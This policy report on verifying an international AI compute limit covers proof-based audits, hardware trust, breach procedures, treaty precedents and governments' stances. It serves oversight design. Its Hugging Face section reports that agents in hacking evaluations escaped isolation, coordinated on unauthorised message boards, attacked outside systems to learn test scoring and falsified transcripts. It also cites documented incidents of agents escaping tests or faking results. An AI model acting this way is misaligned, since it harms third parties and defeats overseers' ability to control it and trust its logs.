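3. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. Devices that the auditor has installed on the network separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. Once the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor names a training step and a random set of numbers within it.
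5. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and feeds the numbers into a proof program, also on its own machines. The program checks that they match the hashes, that the arithmetic is right and that the running total of FLOP is below the limit.
6. The program produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes. Nobody could feasibly make a valid proof without numbers that pass the checks, so the auditor can accept it without seeing them.

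The rule in the fifth step is a simple sum:

total after this step = total after the previous step + FLOP in this step ≤ 3.2 × 10²⁶

The auditor would sample 4,605 entries from each table of numbers it checks. If 1% of a table were false, the chance of missing every false entry would be about 10⁻²⁰, by the same formula as for the hourly logs. That figure applies only to the tables the auditor selects. The network devices are also essential, because without them all the evidence would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

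This design would remove the need for a separate cluster that both governments trust, which is a serious obstacle to re-running work. The developer repeats the calculation itself, so the secrets stay in the building. A little information still leaks, since the auditor could infer the model's number of layers and approximate scale. The sum also covers only the declared run, so it would not include a second model on chips without network devices.

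### How far the proposal has got

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add about 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept is roughly 36 months away, around mid-2029. If those percentages held for the hypothetical run, which costs $432 million at $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay an extra $9 million to $43 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times, based on older methods that prove nearly every operation. The newer design has much lower overhead because it checks samples and lets ordinary chips do the calculation first.

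These are the paper's own estimates, and nobody has tested the full system. The paper does report measurements for one large part of the overhead, which comes from forcing chips to give exactly the same result every time. This slowed training by 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. The 2–10% estimate is for a model with 405 billion parameters on thousands of chips.

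The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model using the arithmetic that chips use in practice. The first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the paper's cost estimate. According to the paper, failure at that scale would mean redesigning the protocol.

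The proposal also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out models that use a few specialised parts at a time, reinforcement learning, training across several sites, and traffic between chips in the same server. Many leading models fall outside its scope in at least one of these ways. The paper describes coverage of these cases as a later addition, but until then a limit on total computing would be easy to evade.

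Another difficulty is that chips occasionally corrupt a number without anyone noticing, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the hypothetical run would have about 2,000 to 22,000 such errors. An auditor who treated every failed check as fraud would accuse honest developers, but excusing every failure would let dishonest developers pass off fraud as chip errors.

A 36-month estimate with this many conditions is a good reason to fund the research, but the authority shouldn't base its first reporting rules on it.

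### Hardware that neither side trusts

Signatures, confidential computing and proofs all run on hardware, and the United States and China may each doubt the other's hardware. China could suspect that an American-designed chip has a hidden channel for sending data out, or that somebody kept a copy of the chip's signing key and could forge its reports. The United States could suspect the same of a Huawei chip.

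Taking some chips apart can't show that the rest are unaltered. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and *Verification for International AI Governance* finds no known way to examine them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. If a spy needed only one altered chip among the 100,000, destroying 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million and have a 1% chance of finding it.

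Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could plant a back door in a jointly developed verification system and later use it to feign compliance. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. These steps don't establish whether the factory built the published design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a finished chip with that design as an unsolved problem.

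Joint manufacture would let both governments watch the chip being made. It is a poor fit for the most advanced chips, because TSMC and NVIDIA would have to reveal trade secrets. It makes more sense for older, simpler chips, which are too slow to train a frontier model but fast enough to run a power meter. Engineers can also examine some of these chips after production.

That favours sensors outside the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. This may be realistic for a meter, but it looks optimistic for network devices, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat building an open device that hashes traffic at 400 gigabits per second as an unsolved engineering problem.

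The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent for external sensors. Its members make unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory with certified sensors whose resolution they have agreed on in advance. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off, or supply its own. An AI agreement could similarly specify a power meter that physically cannot take more than one reading a minute. The host could test the meter before installation, and even a dishonest operator could not use it to collect the 1,000 readings a second that leak data.

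Simple equipment is also easier to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

If the two sides can't agree on one device, each could install its own on the same cable, and a third could come from another country. All three would hash the traffic, and any mismatch would raise an alarm. Only the developer's device would keep a readable copy. Each device could generate its signing key after installation, while both sides watched, so the manufacturer couldn't copy the key beforehand.

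The authority should begin with jointly tested power meters of limited resolution. It could accept the AI chips' own signatures as supporting evidence, without asking either government to rely on them for its security.

### Who may see what, and for how long

Technical protection achieves little if officials can freely pass on the records they receive. The treaty should bar the authority from sharing developers' records with intelligence services or trade ministries. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action that works through the hardware. The same rule would suit sealed records, with two officials of different nationalities approving each opening. The authority should also log every access and later tell each developer which people viewed its records.

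The second-by-second log of the whole 90-day run would take up only about 28 terabytes, so storage cost is no reason to delete any of it. Keeping old records does give a thief more to steal, but a developer that deletes them too early destroys evidence that could clear it. The retention period should therefore start when the run ends, and an open question should suspend deletion until the authority closes it. The periods below are illustrative.

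| Record | Who may see it | How long the holder keeps it | On what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry for a site | Regulator and authority; for military containers, the authority sees the chip count but not the location | Five years after the site closes | Treaty duty to register |
| Daily and weekly reports | Regulator and a named team at the authority | Two years after the run | Treaty duty to report |
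| Hourly summaries | Regulator; the authority on written request | One year after the run | National law; the request must state the question |
| Second-by-second log | Developer; auditors at the site, for the hours they select | One year after the run | Random audit or an open question |
| Hashes of logs and models | Regulator and authority | Permanently | Treaty duty to report |
| Weights, training data and code | Developer only; an agreed program may test them in the neutral data centre | The centre erases its copy after the verdict | Developer's consent or a council decision |
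| Inspectors' photographs and notes | Inspection team, after the host has checked for unrelated secrets | Two years after the question closes | Written mandate for the inspection |
| Names of employees who report concerns | A small, separate office at the authority | As long as the employee needs protection | Treaty rules on whistleblowers |
| Verdicts | Everyone | Permanently | Treaty duty to publish |

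## Ruling on a suspected breach and enforcing the ruling

In the fifth week of the hypothetical training run, 20,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips left the main job. If they were secretly training a second model at full rate, that model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the fifteenth day. A ruling three months later would be too late to stop the training, and by then the developer could have copied the weights to other sites. The authority therefore needs deadlines measured in days, and the national regulator needs the power to freeze the disputed work during the inquiry.

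### From anomaly to ruling

The proposed deadlines below run from the first day of the suspect work. The last two columns show how much computation the suspect chips could have done by each deadline, one for the 20,000 stray chips and one for a whole cluster running training disguised as inference.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated query | Authority's software | Day 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
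| Explanation | Developer | Day 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| National inquiry | Regulator | Day 8 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| International inspection | Authority's inspectors | Day 12 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Finding | Independent panel | Day 14 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Remedy | Regulator, then other states | From day 14 | | |
| Appeal | Separate tribunal | Filed by day 21, decided by day 42 | | |

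A run using the whole cluster would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the authority sent its query on day 2, it could rule when the run was about half done. It could notice the problem as late as day 16 and still rule before the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the treaty gave the developer 30 days to reply, the run would pass that threshold before the developer had to answer.

Software sends the developer a query identifying the daily record that departs from the plan, so no official has to accuse anyone. The developer must explain what the chips were doing and support the explanation with evidence. If the stored log matches the explanation, the case ends on day 4.

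If the log does not match, or no answer arrives, the regulator should put a hold on the disputed chips that day. The developer could still use them to serve customers, but only in small groups with slow links between them, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as a way to make large training runs impractical. The hold would stop the second model's training at about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would protect the limit more than any later step. A mistaken hold would cost at most $960,000 a day in idle chips at the assumed rent, or $9.6 million by day 14. The authority should refund that loss if the panel clears the developer.

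The regulator needs legal powers to investigate a suspected breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, recommends such powers for California. Officials could compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specified questions, and examine its systems with outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

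Four days is very little time for an international inspection. The nearest recent comparison is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, spread over two and a half weeks. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse, and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Treaty inspectors should therefore answer one narrow question by day 12, such as whether the 20,000 chips trained a model, and leave the causes to a longer investigation.

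OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Those terms may be reasonable for a voluntary inquiry, but a party suspected of breaching a treaty shouldn't choose which dates inspectors can examine.

The panel could find that the developer complied, that it broke the rules, or that the evidence is inconclusive. If missing logs caused the uncertainty, the hold should continue until the developer accounts for the chips in some other way. Otherwise, a developer that broke the rules would benefit from losing its logs. An appeal should suspend fines and trade penalties, which the tribunal can't easily reverse, but leave the hold in place.

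The number of cases seems manageable. Suppose the authority monitors 50 sites, and each has a 2% chance of an innocent mismatch each day. The software would send one query a day on average. If explanations settled 90% of them and national inquiries settled 80% of the rest, inspectors would travel about seven times a year.

An undeclared site produces no daily records, so the authority would have to query the host government and begin inspecting within days. The host could erase data in that time, but it would struggle to remove 100,000 chips and their cooling and power equipment.

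### What happened after the IAEA found a breach

The IAEA follows a similar sequence up to the finding of a breach. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can declare a state non-compliant and refer it to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues explain that the agency can't impose penalties itself. The Security Council can order trade restrictions, travel bans, asset freezes or military action, but each member state must carry out the sanctions through its own laws.

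In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. The board declared it non-compliant on 1 April, less than two months after the request. The Security Council only called on North Korea to cooperate, because China, which has a veto, opposed sanctions. An agreement with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The board referred the case again in February 2003. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon.

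The Iranian case moved slowly even before it reached the Security Council. The secret programme came to light in August 2002, but the board declared Iran non-compliant only in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran for much of that time, so some of the delay was deliberate. The hypothetical cluster could have completed more than 40 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period.

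Sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Wasil and colleagues report that IAEA inspections showed Iran was initially complying. Iran then reduced its compliance. A country has little reason to correct a breach if another government can restore the penalties anyway, so an AI ruling should state the conditions for ending each penalty and require members to end it once those conditions are met.

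The IAEA's board could make a finding quickly when it chose to, as it did on North Korea in 1993. Enforcement was much slower because it depended on the Security Council, where five governments hold vetoes. The United States and China are two of the five, so the Council would be of little use against either country's developers. An AI authority would need remedies that regulators, markets and supplier countries can apply without the Council.

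### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger inspection power on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspected state can't refuse, and that inspectors can begin within 12 hours of notifying it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it. This is close to the reversed default suggested earlier for AI inspections.

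Yet no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The usual explanations concern the risks to the accuser. A government has to support its request with evidence, which may expose its spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent and the accuser looks foolish or malicious. The accused can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's chemical plants. Members have quieter options, such as asking for clarification in private, and the OPCW investigated attacks in Syria through fact-finding missions instead. After decades without a challenge inspection, the first request would also look like a grave accusation.

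The Syrian case shows that the OPCW can act by majority vote when a veto blocks the Security Council. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who had carried out chemical attacks. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, which was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons.

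An AI authority shouldn't wait for one government to accuse another before inspecting a site. Its rules could require an inspection when, for example, missing chip-hours exceed the 0.3% limit and the developer can't explain them. The authority could also inspect a few sites at random every year, so that an inspection would imply no more guilt than a tax audit does.

### Peer review without a treaty

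The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, was not created by a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It issues 40 recommendations, and experts from other governments assess whether each country has adopted them and whether they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to improve before the FATF considers listing it.

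Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to correct their weaknesses under closer monitoring. The FATF asks other governments to take protective measures against countries on the "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks tend to examine payments from listed countries more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it.

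AI regulators could review one another in the same way. Reviewers would check whether a regulator verifies signatures, answers the authority's queries on time and acts on findings. Chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers could then question customers in listed countries more closely. Governments could start these reviews without a treaty, and the reviews would target the weak regulators that make international oversight necessary.

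A review that takes a year or more would be too slow to stop a training run, so it can only supplement the day-by-day procedure. It would also be weaker against powerful countries. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF has never listed it. The FATF, which decides by consensus, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

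Listing a country also harms people who had no part in the violation, since banks may drop small customers there to avoid the paperwork. An AI list should therefore name the specific failure, such as unchecked data-centre records, so that suppliers can limit their caution to the companies involved.

### Sanctions and who can block them

| Sanction | Who bears the cost | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
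| Publicity | The developer, through lost customers and investors | The authority's council, if it has to approve publication |
| Loss of certification | Every AI company in the country, including honest ones | The country's allies on the council |
| Limits on chip supply | Developers waiting for chips, and chip makers that lose sales | Major supplier countries, especially the United States and Taiwan |
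| Exclusion from markets | The developer and its foreign customers | Governments of large markets, or the home government by threatening retaliation |
| Fines through national law | The developer's shareholders | The home regulator, government or courts |
| Ordered pause | The developer, and customers if the chips serve them | The home government, which controls the police |

Publicity is the easiest sanction to impose. It works best on companies that sell to cautious customers and has little effect on a military laboratory. Limits on chip supply come too late to affect the training run that prompted them.

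In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

That depends on what stops and for how long. If the hypothetical developer has yearly sales of $20 billion, a fine at the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. Idling the whole cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so it would take 125 days to cost as much as the fine. Losing a product launch to a competitor could cost far more than the idle chips, which is probably why a pause would frighten a leading developer and why its government would be slow to order one.

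A home government can stop a fine or a pause by doing nothing. It has less control over whether foreign markets exclude a company, although it can make exclusion expensive for the countries that impose it. The EU already faces this problem. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, investigations of the two companies could increase tension with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

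The authority should begin with penalties on the developer. A late record would lead to a public notice, a false one to a fine, and a concealed training run to a pause. Penalties on the whole country, such as loss of certification or limits on chips, should follow only if that country's regulator refuses to act, because they also hurt companies that obeyed the rules.

A pause does not affect a model that the developer has already trained. The regulator could order the developer to lock away the model's weights, but checking that no copy remains is difficult. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work on the family of internal models involved and locked the weights. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version it had since found. OpenAI was looking for its own model and had good reason to find every copy, whereas a developer under penalty might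 keep one.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments, and many of their tasks were impossible. METR found that about 1,200 agents shared information on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

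| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access; an internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network; responders trace it to a hacking evaluation and decide not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under heavy agent activity; OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
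| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents; it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model involved |

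The authority's standard records would probably have looked normal throughout, because the chips were only running models and the agents escaped through an approved internal service. Even the server failure on 4 July could have looked like an ordinary fault.

The scan on 27 June and the internet traffic from work that was supposed to be isolated were much clearer warnings. A network monitor outside the agents' environment might have detected that traffic in May. But the authority would have needed access to such a monitor or to OpenAI's security alerts, neither of which is part of basic chip telemetry.

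OpenAI had some of this information, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed several signs and failed to act on them. By 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the failure on 5 July didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

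When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it found credentials that its agents had taken and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. An authority that received confidential reports from both developers and victims could have searched for such matches sooner.

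A duty to report any escape from isolation within 24 hours would have given the regulator notice by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in. The regulator could have asked OpenAI to stop the evaluation until it had fixed the problem. That might not have been enough, since OpenAI made repairs on 5 and 6 July and the agents got around them within days. The regulator would therefore have needed outside experts to attack the repaired system before allowing a restart.

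The procedure for training runs would have been too slow once the evaluations resumed. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, before the developer's deadline for answering the first query would have passed. In incidents like this, the developer has to stop its own systems. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. The treaty could impose a similar rule on developers and let the authority check whether they followed it.

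OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI makes the claim in hindsight, and METR did not check the claims in its report. Text records can also be falsified. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, but it means that an auditor can't assume only the developer might have reason to alter a log. The authority should require copies of logs that agents can't edit.

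The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Under a treaty, once the immediate danger had passed, investigators could use that access to find out why the incident happened.

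### Gaps in the EU's reporting duty

By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Hugging Face attack a year later was therefore an early test of the EU's rules, and they worked in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked three organisations during tests, both told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to Commission officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

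It is less clear that the law required OpenAI to report. The AI Act's reporting duty covers only "serious incidents". LawAI points out that the definition was written for AI systems in use and covers death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

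The Commission's guidelines and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, address this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty exists to inform regulators about dangerous models, but neither document binds the courts. It is also uncertain whether near misses count. If they don't, the scan on 27 June might not have been reportable, even though it was the best chance to prevent the attack.

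Another gap is the act's weak coverage of models that a developer keeps internal, such as the one that led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the break-in. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the act, including the internal model's role. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

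Other incidents suggest that these gaps matter. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

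OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether it arrived promptly.

Even complete reports could include only what developers know. In November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. She had therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

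The EU's response has also been slow compared with the length of a training run. The Commission sent its first binding information requests on 29 August and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies but might delay the decision until January, about six months after the attack. The hypothetical cluster could complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

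An international reporting duty could avoid much of the uncertainty by listing events that a developer can observe. LawAI's proposals for California would require developers to report events such as a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. The international duty would apply to the developer and cover all its general-purpose models, because public information doesn't show whether the internal model behind the July attack used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for them.

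Reporting also has to be safer than keeping quiet. The EU's code of practice does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests also protecting those who report from sanctions, as aviation does. But full protection could let a careless developer escape responsibility simply by filing a report. A better rule would forbid penalties based only on a prompt and honest report, but allow them for ignoring earlier warnings. Under that rule, OpenAI would have risked no penalty by reporting the scan on 27 June, but could have faced one for letting the evaluation continue.

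## Political obstacles to creating the authority

Every power described so far, from automated queries to ordered pauses, requires the consent of the governments it would bind. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, publicly disagree about whether an international body should make rules for AI.

### What governments have said

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI, which reviews research once a year and has no power over anyone. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States had asked for a recorded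 vote. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Newsday also quotes her refusal to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

The United States took the same position in September, when the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as reported in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government that objects to a panel of scientists will object more strongly to foreign officials who can ask why 20,000 chips stopped training. But Lovelace also promised American support for "like-minded nations working together", which leaves some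 room for an arrangement among allies.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite side at the Security Council. According to the Russian technology outlet CNews, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, and Fu said the opposing view would help some major powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly. China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang called for in July 2025 and the Chinese government suggested basing in Shanghai. The proposal stressed helping developing countries and aligning national rules and technical standards.

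China gives up little by supporting UN rules as long as nobody asks to inspect a Chinese data centre. A government can favour a larger UN role and still keep its own clusters secret, so China's speeches and votes are weak evidence that it would accept a telemetry duty.

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers, mostly from smaller AI powers, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway and Finland initiated the call. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times describes this as a body under the UN framework, but the leaders' text doesn't specify whether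 the institution would be part of that framework or what verification would involve.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent from the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

Britain and France are, however, open to international action. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France called the Security Council meeting, where it argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Legally, that argument would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international security.

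On 9 November, President Macron hosted talks that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, signed it. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing the results, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The declaration lists verification as an urgent priority but gives no method for it. The French communiqué included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign.

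### The vote on Russia's draft

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft supports the scientific panel and a yearly UN discussion called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. The article quotes the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, who said the supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future.

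The draft put to the vote would not create an agency or require any developer to report anything, including telemetry. The full Assembly still has to consider it in December.

A vote against the Russian draft is very weak evidence of a government's view of international oversight, because many of the objections concerned wording or procedure. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft even though it had helped to launch the leaders' call two months earlier.

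The draft passed by 22 votes, but sources disagree on the number of abstentions. Sputnik and CNews give 42, while EconoTimes gives 47 and cites a UN press release. With 47 abstentions, turnout would be 183, close to the totals EconoTimes gives for two other votes at the same session, on trade (184) and dust storms (183). But EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on trade, so it may have copied one figure into the wrong place.

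Only 79 countries backed a Russian text supporting the panel, compared with the 117 that voted in February to appoint it. Support for a UN mandate for an AI authority may therefore depend partly on which government introduces it.

| Government | Leaders' call, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November | Russian draft, 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Attended but did not sign | Spoke against |
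| China | Did not sign | Did not sign | Voted for |
| Russia | Did not sign | Did not sign | Introduced it |
| India | Did not sign | Did not sign | Voted for |
| Britain | Did not sign | Signed | Said it lacked consensus |
| France | Did not sign | Signed | EU spoke against |
| Japan | Did not sign | Signed | Voted against |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Objected, mainly to the procedure |
| Norway | Signed | Signed | Voted against |

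### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have been more practical in private than at the UN. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

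The United States and China do not even use the same name for their AI talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

Still, the dialogue is the only arrangement so far that commits both governments to discuss AI risks regularly. It also accommodates the American objection to global governance, because Washington has a say over everything it produces.

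### Companies and scientists

The leading companies have asked for more oversight than their home government wants. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. The evaluators would have employee-like access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

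Both companies also signed the Paris Declaration, along with Microsoft, Mistral AI and five others. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise matters because the July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation. But they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which lets each company decide how much evaluators may see.

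The White House accord of 29 September covers a different group of companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both texts. None of these commitments would require a company to send a machine-signed record to a foreign official.

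Scientists are divided as well. The roughly 400 who asked for an international oversight body in October believe that no single country can manage the risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a treaty on large training runs would target the wrong technology. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument against oversight, because the agents did real damage without anyone having shown that they were as intelligent as people.

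### Rivalry and military secrecy

According to CNews, Trump told the UN that the United States is well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intends to stay there. A government with that aim would see an international authority as a way to slow it down.

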